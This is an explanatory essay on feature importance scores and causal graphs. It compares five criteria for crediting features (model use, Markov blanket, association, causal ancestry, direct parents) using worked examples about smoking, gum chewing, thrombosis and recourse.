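# Causal ancestry as a criterion for feature importance

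## Causal graphs and feature importance scores

Feature importance methods score how much each input of a predictive model matters. An analyst fits a model that predicts some outcome, say cancer, from the columns of a dataset, and then computes a score for each column. Some people use these scores to check what the model relies on. Others use them to learn about the outcome itself, for instance to decide which genes to test in laboratory experiments. One proposal for this second use, the ancestor criterion, is to credit a column only if it is a direct or indirect cause of the outcome. A small example can introduce most of the causal vocabulary and formulas needed to judge this proposal.

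*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives an example in which smoking causes cancer and also makes people more likely to chew gum. Earache leads to gum chewing too, because doctors recommend gum to people with earaches. A researcher wants to predict cancer but has data only on gum chewing and earache, not on smoking. If the model uses only earache, any score based on predictive value is zero, because earache and cancer are independent. If it uses only gum chewing, that feature looks important, because many chewers smoke. If it uses both, earache gains importance as well.

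Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a fifth of people smoke, a tenth have an earache, and the two are unrelated. People chew gum exactly when they smoke or have an earache. Smokers get cancer at a rate of 20%, everyone else at 2%. The cancer rate is then 5.6%, both overall and among people with earaches. Among gum chewers, those without an earache must all be smokers, so their risk is 20%. Those with an earache chew gum whether or not they smoke, so only a fifth of them are smokers and their risk is 5.6%. A model given both gum chewing and earache therefore predicts better by using earache, and a careless reader of the scores might conclude that earaches protect against cancer.

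### Reading a causal graph

The features are gum chewing and earache, the input variables the model uses to make its prediction. The target is the real-world outcome, cancer, and the model output is the predicted risk, such as 20%. Output and target are easy to confuse, but editing the earache column in a patient's file changes only the predicted risk, not the patient's actual risk.

A causal graph has an arrow from A to B wherever A directly causes B, and it contains no cycles. The graph of the example is short:

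earache → gum chewing ← smoking → cancer

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and any variable with a directed path into the target is a causal ancestor of it. Smoking is a parent of cancer, meaning an ancestor one arrow away. If tobacco taxes affect who smokes, they are also an ancestor of cancer, two arrows away. Weight loss caused by cancer would be a descendant. Gum chewing is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of cancer. It is a proxy, because it is correlated with cancer only through their common cause, smoking. It is also a collider on the path from earache to smoking, because two arrows on that path point into it.

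The graph determines which variables can be statistically associated. Martin and Haufe (2026) set out the standard rules in *cc-Shapley*, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In these rules, a path may follow arrows in either direction. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share its value.

The chain from taxes through smoking to cancer is open, so it carries association until a researcher conditions on smoking. The same is true of the fork in which smoking causes both gum chewing and cancer. Among smokers alone, or among non-smokers alone, gum chewing does not help predict cancer. Gum chewing is a collider on the path from earache to smoking, so that path is closed until a researcher conditions on gum chewing or any of its descendants.

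A set of variables d-separates A and B if it blocks every path between them, and A and B are then independent given that set. Earache and cancer are d-separated when we condition on nothing, but not when we condition on gum alone. They are d-separated again when we condition on both gum and smoking, because smoking blocks the path between gum and cancer.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. It fails in an example from *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024), in which the target equals 1 when two fair coins differ. Each coin is a parent of the target, yet either coin alone is independent of it. Faithfulness would also fail if a cause's effects along two paths cancelled out. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) need faithfulness for one of their proofs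 in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*. They call it often reasonable and point to simulations in which sparse graphs of Gaussian variables generally satisfied it.

### Observing a value and setting it

Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one per variable. Each has the form

$$V_i = u_i(V_{pa(i)}, \varepsilon_i),$$

where $V_{pa(i)}$ are the parents of $V_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, independent across variables. In the example, the equation for gum chewing returns "yes" if smoking or earache is "yes". The equation for cancer takes smoking and a random draw. The full graph includes variables that nobody measured, such as smoking, while the features are only the measured ones.

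An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and so deletes every arrow into X. With the numbers above, people who chew gum have a cancer rate of about 15%, since five in seven of them smoke. If a public health agency made everyone chew gum, do(gum=yes), the overall rate would stay at 5.6%, because chewing gum would no longer be evidence of smoking. The rate among smokers is 20%, and it would also be 20% if everyone were made to smoke, because nothing in this graph causes both smoking and cancer.

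The do-operator also applies to a model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the real quantities they represent are causally related. Changing the gum entry in the file changes the predicted risk, so the gum input is a cause of the model's output even though gum does not cause cancer.

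### The scores

Several scores start from a value function, which measures the predictive worth of a set of features $S$. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, write it as

$$\nu(S) = \min_{g \in G(\emptyset)} E[\ell(g(x), y)] - \min_{g \in G(S)} E[\ell(g(x), y)].$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss, a measure of prediction error, and $G(S)$ contains all predictors that use only the features in $S$. So $\nu(S)$ is how much the best predictor in $G(S)$ reduces the error compared with the best constant guess. Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ features and $i$ one of them.

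The bivariate score, $\nu(\{i\})$, is what the feature is worth alone. Genome-wide association studies commonly rank genetic variants this way.

The ablation score, $\nu(F) - \nu(F \setminus \{i\})$, is the drop in $\nu$ when the analyst deletes feature $i$ and refits the model on the rest. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed this procedure under the name leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO).

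Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,[\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)].$$

Add the features one at a time in a random order, and $\phi_i$ is the average gain at the moment feature $i$ arrives.

Marginal contribution importance (MCI) takes the largest such gain instead of the average:

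$$\max_{S \subseteq F} [\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)].$$

Catav and colleagues derive MCI from three requirements. A feature's score must be at least its ablation score, removing other features must never raise it, and it must be the smallest score that meets both conditions. They object to Shapley values because duplicating a feature changes the scores, whereas MCI scores stay the same. For a target that is true when $f_1$ holds together with at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$, Shapley values give 0.65 to $f_1$ and 0.15 to each of the others. Adding three copies of $f_1$ lowers its score to 0.15 and raises those of $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 0.18, so a scientist who measured a suspected mechanism several times would see it fall in the ranking.

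With squared error as the loss and a scale on which both features together are worth 100, the four scores for the gum example are as follows.

| Score | Earache | Gum chewing |
|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | 0 | 71 |
| Ablation (LOCO) | 29 | 100 |
| Shapley | 14 | 86 |
| MCI | 29 | 100 |

Permutation importance needs no refitting. The analyst keeps one model $f$, shuffles a single column, and records how much the error grows:

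$$E[\ell(f(\tilde{X}_i, X_{-i}), Y)] - E[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where $\tilde{X}_i$ is the shuffled column and $X_{-i}$ stands for the other features. Leo Breiman introduced the idea for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. Shuffling breaks the link between the column and the target, but it also breaks the links between the column and the other features. In the gum example it produces people with an earache who chew no gum. The data contain no such person, so the score depends partly on whatever the model happens to output for them.

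*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) found that the original version overrates correlated features and proposed a conditional one. The formula stays the same, but $\tilde{X}_i$ now follows the distribution of $X_i$ given the other features, which in practice means shuffling only among similar cases. The paper's motivating example is hospitals, where complication rates and death rates rise together because some hospitals take sicker patients. Once the data include severity of illness, the complication rate adds little or nothing to predicting deaths, and only a conditional score can reflect that.

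The scores so far are global, one number per feature for a whole dataset. Shapley values also come in a local form that divides up the model output for a single case $x$, as in the widely used SHAP software. The payoff of a set $S$ is then the output when only the features in $S$ are known, and somebody has to decide what to do about the rest. There are two usual choices:

$$v_{marg}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})], \qquad v_{cond}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

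The marginal version fills in the missing features $\bar{S}$ from the whole population, while the conditional version uses only cases that match $x$ on the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions give the same Shapley values when the features are mutually independent but generally differ otherwise.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional Shapley values with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ both record the same fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2. Marginal Shapley values assign the whole difference of 1/2 to $x_1$. Conditional Shapley values assign 1/4 to each feature, including $x_2$, which the model does not use. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional", but this is accurate only for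 interventions on the model's inputs, not on the world.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, is local too. It perturbs the case $x$ many times, runs the model on each perturbed copy $z$, and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear with few terms, to the outputs:

$$\arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to $x$, $z'$ is a simplified description of the copy (for a text, which words are present), and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity in $g$. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

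### Explaining the model and explaining the data

Catav and colleagues distinguish an engineer, who wants to know how a particular model behaves, from a scientist, who uses the model only to study a disease. Suppose several genes are almost perfectly correlated and the model happens to use one of them. The engineer wants only that gene to get credit, while the scientist wants all of the genes to score equally because they carry the same information.

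Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both uses. They fitted a model of loan default and simulated applicants resetting their features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted odds of default fell much further when marginal rather than conditional Shapley values determined the order. This is expected because resetting a feature that the model ignores doesn't change its prediction.

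For the scientist's case, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. This time the conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal values did. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so it helped that conditional values spread credit across the group. But the choice of model was part of the problem, since marginal values also did better with an elastic net, a regression that keeps correlated genes together.

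Permutation importance, marginal Shapley values and LIME describe one fitted model. Bivariate scores, ablation and MCI describe the data more directly, because they compare the best predictions possible from different sets of features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that a score based on refitting compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. Conditional Shapley values fall between these groups, because they average a single model's output according to the correlations in the data.

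Harel and colleagues prove that the distinction remains even for a perfect model. For example, if a target depends only on height and a dataset lists height in both centimetres and inches, one perfect model can use only the centimetres and another only the inches. A score that gives zero to any feature a model ignores would give zero to inches for the first model and to centimetres for the second. If the scores for the data had to match those of every perfect model, both columns would get zero, although height completely determines the target.

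Explaining the data can also mean more than one task. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, who may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease, or whether it still adds information once the others are known. Earache, for example, is unassociated with cancer but adds information once gum chewing is known, while height in inches is associated with its target but adds nothing once height in centimetres is known. Ewald and colleagues argue that no single score can give insight into both kinds of association.

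## Five criteria for deciding which features deserve credit

Every importance score ranks features, and it also splits them into those that get some credit and those that get none. Researchers have put the dividing line in five main places. A feature may earn credit because

- changing its value in the file changes the model output (the model-use criterion);
- it improves the best possible prediction even when all the other features are known (the blanket criterion);
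- it is statistically associated with the target (the association criterion);
- it has a directed path into the target (the ancestor criterion);
- it has an arrow straight into the target (the parent criterion).

A few more variables in the smoking example are enough to separate all five. Let tobacco taxes differ between regions and affect who smokes, and let both cancer and dieting cause weight loss:

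tobacco tax → smoking → cancer → weight loss ← dieting

earache → gum chewing ← smoking

Suppose a hospital now records all six features, including smoking, but still runs an old model whose only inputs are gum chewing and earache. If faithfulness holds, the features get credit as follows.

| Feature | Model use | Blanket | Association | Ancestor | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco tax | no | no | yes | yes | no |
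| Smoking | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gum chewing | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Earache | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Weight loss | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dieting | no | yes | no | no | no |

No two columns match, and no feature meets all five criteria. Earache gets credit only because this model takes it as an input, and dieting only because it helps interpret weight loss.

### Model use

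Only the first column depends on the model. If the hospital switched to a model that reads smoking, weight loss and dieting, every entry in that column would flip except the one for tobacco tax.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) defines the set of features a model uses, but only for simple cases. In a linear model, the set contains the features with non-zero coefficients. It can include a feature unrelated to the target. In the paper's example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a marker for it differs between them. A good model subtracts the sex-specific baseline from the marker, so sex gets a non-zero coefficient even though it is independent of the disease.

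Changing a feature can mean editing its value in the model's input or changing it in the world, and the two can affect the output differently. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $X_2$ is independent of the target $Y$. The best model adds the two features and recovers $Y$ exactly. Editing only the $X_2$ input changes the output. But if $X_2$ changes in the world, $X_1$ shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the output stays the same. The model-use criterion concerns edits to the input, so it credits $X_2$.

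### The Markov blanket

The blanket criterion takes its name from the Markov blanket. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning*, define this as the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the target. In symbols, it is the smallest $S \subseteq F$ for which

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp F \setminus S \mid S,$$

where $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of" and $F$ is the set of all features.

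Under faithfulness, the target's Markov blanket is unique and consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For cancer, these are smoking (a parent), weight loss (a child) and dieting (another parent of weight loss). Dieting is independent of cancer and so uninformative on its own, but it belongs in the blanket because, among patients who lost weight, those who did not diet are more likely to have cancer. Tobacco taxes are a more distant ancestor of cancer, and the blanket excludes them because they affect cancer only through smoking.

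Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003), in *Towards Principled Feature Selection*, connected the blanket with an existing definition of relevance from feature selection, the task of choosing inputs for a model. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) gives the connection as an equivalence. Under faithfulness, feature $X_i$ belongs to the blanket if and only if

$$I(X_i; Y \mid F \setminus \{X_i\}) > 0.$$

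Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when $X_i$ and $Y$ are independent given the rest. The ablation score measures roughly the same thing, while the bivariate score measures association. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package of importance methods, treats this distinction as central. It also warns that scores based on prediction error are not equivalent to general measures of statistical dependence.

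Without faithfulness, a target can have several blankets. In the earlier height example, the centimetre column and the inch column are each a blanket on their own. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) shows that every blanket contains all the features that add information given all the others. Neither height column adds information given the other, so a rule that credits only such features would credit neither.

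The blanket also depends on what the hospital records. *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017) gives a rule that still works with hidden variables. The blanket contains every feature adjacent to the target, plus every feature connected to it by a path on which all the variables in between are colliders. If the hospital stops recording smoking, taxes and gum chewing both become adjacent to cancer, because no recorded feature can separate them from it. Earache then joins the blanket because its path to cancer runs through gum chewing, which is a collider, and all five remaining features are in the blanket.

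Ewald and colleagues point out that a feature can be redundant given one set of features but not given another. For example, gum chewing adds no information if smoking is known, but it does if only taxes are known.

Dropping smoking from the records also affects the parent criterion, because taxes would then count as a direct cause of cancer in the graph of recorded variables. Taxes are an ancestor of cancer whether or not smoking is recorded.

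### Association and blood relation

Janssen and colleagues proposed a rule for scores meant to explain data that looks causal at first sight. Their blood relation axiom reads

$$Imp(x_i) > 0 \iff X_i \in BR_G(Y).$$

A feature gets positive importance if and only if it is blood-related to the target in the full causal graph $G$, which includes unmeasured variables. Two variables are blood-related if one is an ancestor of the other or if they have a common ancestor. The term comes from family trees. Cancer and dieting are not blood-related although both cause weight loss, just as two people who have a child together need not be blood relatives.

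The features blood-related to cancer are taxes, smoking, gum chewing and weight loss, exactly the ones in the association column. The match follows from the rules for reading a graph. When a researcher conditions on nothing, a path carries association only if it contains no collider. Imagine following such a path from a feature to the target. Once an arrow points forward, no later arrow can point backward, because the two would meet at a collider. That leaves three possibilities:

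- All the arrows point forward, and the feature is an ancestor of the target.
- All the arrows point backward, and the feature is a descendant of the target.
- The arrows point backward at first and then forward, and the variable at the turning point is a common ancestor.

These are the three kinds of blood relation. Janssen and colleagues equate blood relation with statistical association, so their axiom is an association criterion stated in terms of graphs.

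The axiom also covers more features than the ancestor criterion. Weight loss is an effect of cancer and gum chewing is only a proxy, but the axiom requires a positive score for both. A method that credited only taxes and smoking would satisfy the ancestor criterion but violate the axiom twice. Janssen and colleagues considered crediting only features with a directed path to the target, but rejected the idea because data alone cannot always distinguish a cause from a proxy. The dataset they built to test their axiom therefore does not test ancestry.

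A weaker rule comes from a different group of researchers. Wilming, Budding and colleagues argued that the features any method picks out should be a subset of those associated with the target. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, adopted the same condition as a tentative definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues call it the statistical association property:

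$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp\!\!\!\perp Y,$$

where $e_j$ is the score of feature $X_j$. If a score differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the feature must be associated with the target.

This implication runs in one direction only. A method would have the property even if it credited no features or only smoking. The property allows credit for weight loss and gum chewing but does not require it. Haufe and colleagues therefore describe the property as necessary but not sufficient for purposes such as checking models and finding targets for intervention. Under faithfulness, someone who credits only ancestors satisfies the statistical association property but not the blood relation axiom.

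### How the criteria nest

Some relations between the criteria follow from the definitions. Every parent is an ancestor, and every ancestor is blood-related to the target. Every associated feature is blood-related too, because a feature with no open path to the target is independent of it. Faithfulness supplies the converse, that every blood-related feature is associated. Under faithfulness, therefore,

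$$\text{parents} \subseteq \text{ancestors} \subseteq \text{blood-related features} = \text{associated features}.$$

So every ancestor is associated with the target, but an associated feature may be an effect or a proxy instead.

The blanket doesn't fit anywhere in this chain because it contains all the parents and children, may omit more distant ancestors, and may include features outside the chain, such as dieting. The set of features that a model uses has no fixed relation to the other sets, since people can build a model on any columns they like. But if the blanket is unique, a model needs only the features in it to predict as well as possible.

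### Two paths that cancel

The chain depends on faithfulness at one point, the step from blood relation to association. A well-known case from Hesslow (1974), which Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, analyses, shows how that step can fail. Birth control pills increase the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood, and decrease it by preventing pregnancy, which itself increases the risk:

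pill → blood chemical → thrombosis

pill → pregnancy → thrombosis

Suppose the baseline risk is 1 in 1,000. The pill produces the chemical in half of the women who take it, and the chemical adds 4 in 1,000 to the risk. Pregnancy adds 5 in 1,000, and 10% of women on the pill become pregnant, compared with 50% of other women. The risks per 1,000 are then

$$\text{with the pill: } 1 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 5 = 3.5$$

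$$\text{without the pill: } 1 + 0.5 \times 5 = 3.5.$$

The pill is a causal ancestor of thrombosis along two paths but is statistically independent of it. Weinberger defines a path-specific effect as, roughly, how much a change in the cause would alter the outcome if only that path transmitted the change. Here the two effects are +2 and −2 per 1,000, so they cancel.

If the data include the blood chemical and pregnancy, the pill adds no further information about thrombosis, so it is not in the blanket. It is also not a parent of thrombosis in this graph. Of the four criteria that do not depend on a model, only ancestry gives the pill credit. The blood relation axiom requires a positive score for the pill, but the statistical association property does not allow one.

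Whether the pill deserves credit here is debatable. Putting every woman on it would leave the overall thrombosis rate unchanged, so the ancestor criterion can give credit to a feature with no total effect. But for a woman who cannot become pregnant, the pill raises the risk from 1 to 3 in 1,000, and her doctor would want to know that.

### Two causes that matter only together

The earlier example of two fair coins, known as exclusive-or, breaks faithfulness in another way. Code the coins $X_1$ and $X_2$ as −1 and +1, and let the target be their product, $Y = X_1 X_2$, which is −1 when they differ. If $X_1 = +1$, then $Y$ equals $X_2$ and is +1 half the time. If $X_1 = -1$, then $Y$ equals $-X_2$ and is again +1 half the time. So

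$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X_1{=}1) = P(Y{=}1 \mid X_1{=}{-}1) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(Y{=}1 \mid X_1{=}1, X_2{=}1) = 1.$$

Both variables are parents of $Y$, so they are also its ancestors and blood-related to it. Both are in the Markov blanket because each adds information about $Y$ once the other is known. They fail only the association criterion.

Martin and Haufe use the product of two variables coded 0 and 1 as their example of features with no individual importance, but each of those features is associated with the target, because the product is 1 a quarter of the time overall and half the time when $X_1 = 1$. Coding the variables as −1 and +1 removes this association, so their point stands. The example is then awkward for the statistical association property, which Haufe also helped to formulate, because a method with that property must give zero importance to both variables even though nothing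 else affects the target.

Martin and Haufe want a score that recognises such combinations. They prove that cc-Shapley, their causal version of Shapley values, gives a score of zero to any feature that is d-separated from the target. Because d-separation is a property of the graph, both variables can still get nonzero scores.

Larger combinations of features can be even harder to spot. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) describes a target that depends on three fair coins coded 0 and 1. With probability 0.9, the target is 1 when the sum of the coins is odd and 0 when it is even. Someone who knows only one or two of the coins can't predict the target better than chance, but someone who knows all three can predict it correctly 90% of the time.

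### How often this happens

An exact failure of faithfulness requires a coincidence in the probabilities. If $X_2$ in the product example were +1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, $Y$ would be +1 in 60% of cases with $X_1 = +1$ and 40% of cases with $X_1 = -1$, so $X_1$ would be associated with the target. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that unfaithful distributions have measure zero, which roughly means that choosing a graph's probabilities at random would have no chance of producing one, but they add that these results depend on somewhat arbitrary mathematical choices. Random draws also poorly describe systems like a thermostat, which adjusts the heating so that outdoor cold has little effect on indoor temperature.

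Near-violations of faithfulness are a bigger practical problem, because an association can exist but be too small to find. If pregnancy added 5.1 in 1,000 to the risk of thrombosis instead of 5, the risk would be 3.51 in 1,000 with the pill and 3.55 without it. Faithfulness would hold, but researchers would need tens of millions of women to detect the difference reliably.

Much weaker coincidences can mislead an analyst who has little data. Lee and colleagues simulated a target that usually equals 1 when exactly one of its three causes equals 1. Each cause is associated with the target, yet a standard search method recovered only 28% of the target's Markov blanket from 100 samples, but all of it from 1,000. Their own method, which can consider four variables at a time, recovered the whole blanket from 100 samples.

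## The case for crediting only causes, and the purposes it does not fit

The ancestor criterion rests on an argument about what happens when people act on importance scores:

1. People use the scores to decide what to change, or to learn what produces an outcome.
2. Changing a feature can change the target only if a directed path runs from the feature to the target.
3. Credit for any other feature therefore misleads these people.

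The second step follows from the structural equations. The target's value depends on its parents and some noise, the parents' values depend on their own parents and noise, and so on back through the graph. If $X$ is not an ancestor of $Y$, the equation for $X$ never comes up in this calculation, so replacing it with a constant makes no difference:

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = P(Y).$$

The same is true for a single person. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, note that if an action cannot affect the target, the person's probability of the outcome does not change. In the earlier example, people who chew gum have a 15% risk of cancer because most of them smoke. A chewer who gives up gum still has a 15% risk.

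The first step is a claim about how people use the scores, and it is often true. Haufe and colleagues cite work in intensive care that uses explanation methods to look for possible treatments. This use makes sense only if changing the feature would change the patient's outcome. But some people use scores for other purposes, and most objections to the ancestor criterion come from those uses.

Even when the goal is to choose interventions, the criterion determines only which features may get credit, not how much. König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, gives the example of a region where mosquitoes reduce income from tourism. Mosquitoes and tourists arrive in the same season, so mosquito numbers and income are positively correlated. Mosquitoes are a causal ancestor of income and deserve credit, but a tourist board that relied on the correlation would try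 to increase their numbers, which would reduce income.

The published views closest to this argument are narrower than the ancestor criterion. König and colleagues recommend acting only on causes of the target, but they apply this rule to giving advice, not to importance scores in general. Haufe and colleagues also warn against acting on features that are not causes, but they require only that a score reflect association.

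In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) examine when a common score identifies direct causes. The score is the average change in the predicted probability when an analyst switches one binary input from 0 to 1 and holds the others fixed. They prove that it is nonzero for the target's parents and zero for all other features if four conditions hold: faithfulness, a model that reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly, no unobserved variables, and no descendants of the target among the features. This is the parent criterion, so tobacco taxes would score zero in a model that includes smoking. The proof relies heavily on the condition about descendants, but analysts can often meet it. For instance, biologists know that genes affect the production of a protein even when they don't know how the genes affect each other.

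If smoking is unobserved, gum chewing gets a nonzero score, and Cheng and colleagues accept such a proxy as a suitable substitute for the missing cause. Earache would also get a nonzero score, but they would remove it by testing whether it is independent of cancer. Accepting gum chewing is reasonable for someone checking whether the model has picked up a trace of smoking, but it doesn't help in choosing what to change, since banning gum would not prevent any cancers.

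### Changing the decision or changing the outcome

Recourse is advice to a person on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. Suppose an insurer predicts cancer from gum chewing alone and charges extra when the predicted risk is above 10%. If a chewer gives up gum, their predicted risk falls from 15% to 2% and they get the cheaper rate, but their actual risk does not change.

König and colleagues call a reversed decision "acceptance" and a better real outcome "improvement". In their main example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent Covid test only if a model rates them as low-risk. A visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening but is just as likely to be infected as before. Vaccination can change both the prediction and the actual risk.

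Two established kinds of recourse aim only at acceptance. Counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the decision. Causal recourse, which Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues developed, treats each recommendation as an action in the world and works out how changing one feature would change others. It is more realistic about what people can do, but its goal is still a different model output. König and colleagues add the target to the causal model and look for the cheapest action $a$ that makes a good outcome likely enough:

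$$\arg\min_a \; cost(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y^{post}=1 \mid do(a), x) \geq \gamma.$$

Here $x$ describes the person before acting, $Y^{post}=1$ is the good outcome afterwards, and $\gamma$ is the required probability. Acting on anything other than a cause of $Y$ takes effort without making the good outcome more likely, so the search can ignore such actions.

They compared the three methods in simulations with known causal models. In the three datasets where some features were not causes of the target, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse produced improvement rates close to zero. One of these datasets simulates an employer who predicts programming skill from causes, such as a degree, and from activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. In this dataset, those two methods recommended only changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, such as adding commits (saved code changes).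 The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

Gaming the model can also fail to get a person accepted once the model is refitted, which companies do regularly. When König and colleagues fitted other models of similar accuracy to the same data, these models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the advice of the first two methods, while acceptance rates for people who had followed the improvement-focused advice barely changed. This is because, if there are no hidden common causes, the relation between the target and the features an optimal model uses stays the same under interventions on causes of the target, but can change under interventions on other features.

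An improvement guarantee also implies an acceptance guarantee. Suppose the model's average score after an action equals the true probability of a good outcome, $\gamma$, and the decision-maker accepts anyone with a score above $t$. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most $t$, so if $\eta$ is the share accepted, $\gamma \leq \eta + (1-\eta)t$. Rearranging gives

$$\eta \geq \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

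With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, at least 90% of those who follow the advice will be accepted.

Advice that leads to real improvement takes more effort to follow, though, and an applicant who only wants the job may prefer to spend an afternoon on GitHub. The causes that matter to that applicant are the causes of the model's output. König and colleagues think recourse should aim for improvement, but they accept that gaming a model may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose.

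Even for improvement, a list of ancestors is only a starting point. Age may be a cause of the outcome, but nobody can change their age. The simulations also gave every method the correct causal knowledge. Haufe and colleagues cite a result by Karimi and others that recourse in general needs perfect knowledge of the structural equations, which observational data alone cannot provide.

### Effects and proxies as discoveries

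A scientist who asks what produces a disease is looking for its causal ancestors. But Haufe and colleagues describe a looser hope for importance scores in science, that they will reveal unknown associations for later experiments to test. For that purpose, effects and proxies can also be findings.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used medical research to sort the features of a diabetes dataset by causal role, and classed hypertension, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke as effects of diabetes. Someone who didn't yet know that diabetes raises the risk of stroke would learn something important from a high score for stroke, but the ancestor criterion would set that score to zero.

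Proxies can help researchers find causes that nobody measured. In the dataset with only gum chewing and earache, neither column is an ancestor of cancer, so a score that followed the ancestor criterion would always be zero. Yet the data contain a strong clue, which is that gum chewers get more cancer. A researcher who asked what else gum chewers have in common might discover the effect of smoking.

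A proxy is useful if the next step is to look for a common cause, but if the next step is an expensive experiment that switches off one gene at a time to prevent a disease, every effect or proxy on the list wastes money. For most scientific uses, it would be better to label each feature as a cause, an effect or a proxy than to give effects and proxies zero importance, although both approaches require the same causal knowledge.

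König's thesis treats scientific inference and recourse as separate goals and argues that "interpretability" has no single definition because people use the word for several incompatible aims.

### Auditing a model

The ancestor criterion can do harm when an auditor wants to know what a model relies on. Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which explanation methods helped researchers discover that a watermark on some images was correlated with the class a model had to predict. The watermark does not cause an image to belong to that class, so the ancestor criterion would give it no credit. The auditor would then see no sign of a problem in a model that may fail as soon as the watermark is absent.

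Protected attributes such as race and sex raise the same problem. Suppose ethnicity has no effect on how well people do a job, but a hiring model uses it because it was correlated with past performance ratings. Crediting only causes would give ethnicity an importance score of zero and hide the discrimination. König and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone is turned away from an event because a model predicts a high Covid risk. The model relies on the person's country of origin, which is associated with the type of vaccine people received there. To contest the decision, the person needs to know that the predicted risk would have been lower with a different country of origin. Advice to get vaccinated would be sound but would not reveal the model's use of country of origin. König and colleagues therefore treat contesting a decision as a separate purpose that requires explanations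 faithful to the model.

A defender of the ancestor criterion could reply that knowing whether a model uses a feature is not enough either. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may use a protected attribute because it carries information about job performance, or to remove its influence on another feature. These cases call for different responses, and telling them apart requires knowing how the data arose. But an auditor has to know that the model uses the attribute before asking which case applies.

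Known causes can still serve as a standard of comparison. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts check whether the features a model responds to match the known direct causes, and trust the model accordingly. This check would catch the watermark, but it would also flag every symptom in a diagnostic model, and it requires model-use scores first.

### Causes of the outcome and causes of the output

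The auditor's objection applies only if the target is the real-world outcome. Janzing and colleagues instead define the target $Y$ as the algorithm's output.

They separate the true feature $\tilde{X}_j$, such as whether a person chews gum, from the input $X_j$, which is the entry in the file. This gives the graph

$$\tilde{X}_j \rightarrow X_j \rightarrow f(X).$$

When an analyst sets the inputs in a set $S$ to chosen values, the edit cuts those inputs off from the true features and leaves the remaining inputs as they were. So

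$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})],$$

which is the value function behind marginal Shapley values.

If the target is the model output, every input that the model uses is a parent of the target. The ancestor criterion then coincides with the model-use criterion and gives credit to the watermark, the gum and the country of origin. An auditor can therefore accept the rule "credit only causes" if it means causes of the output, but the rule is incomplete unless it specifies the target.

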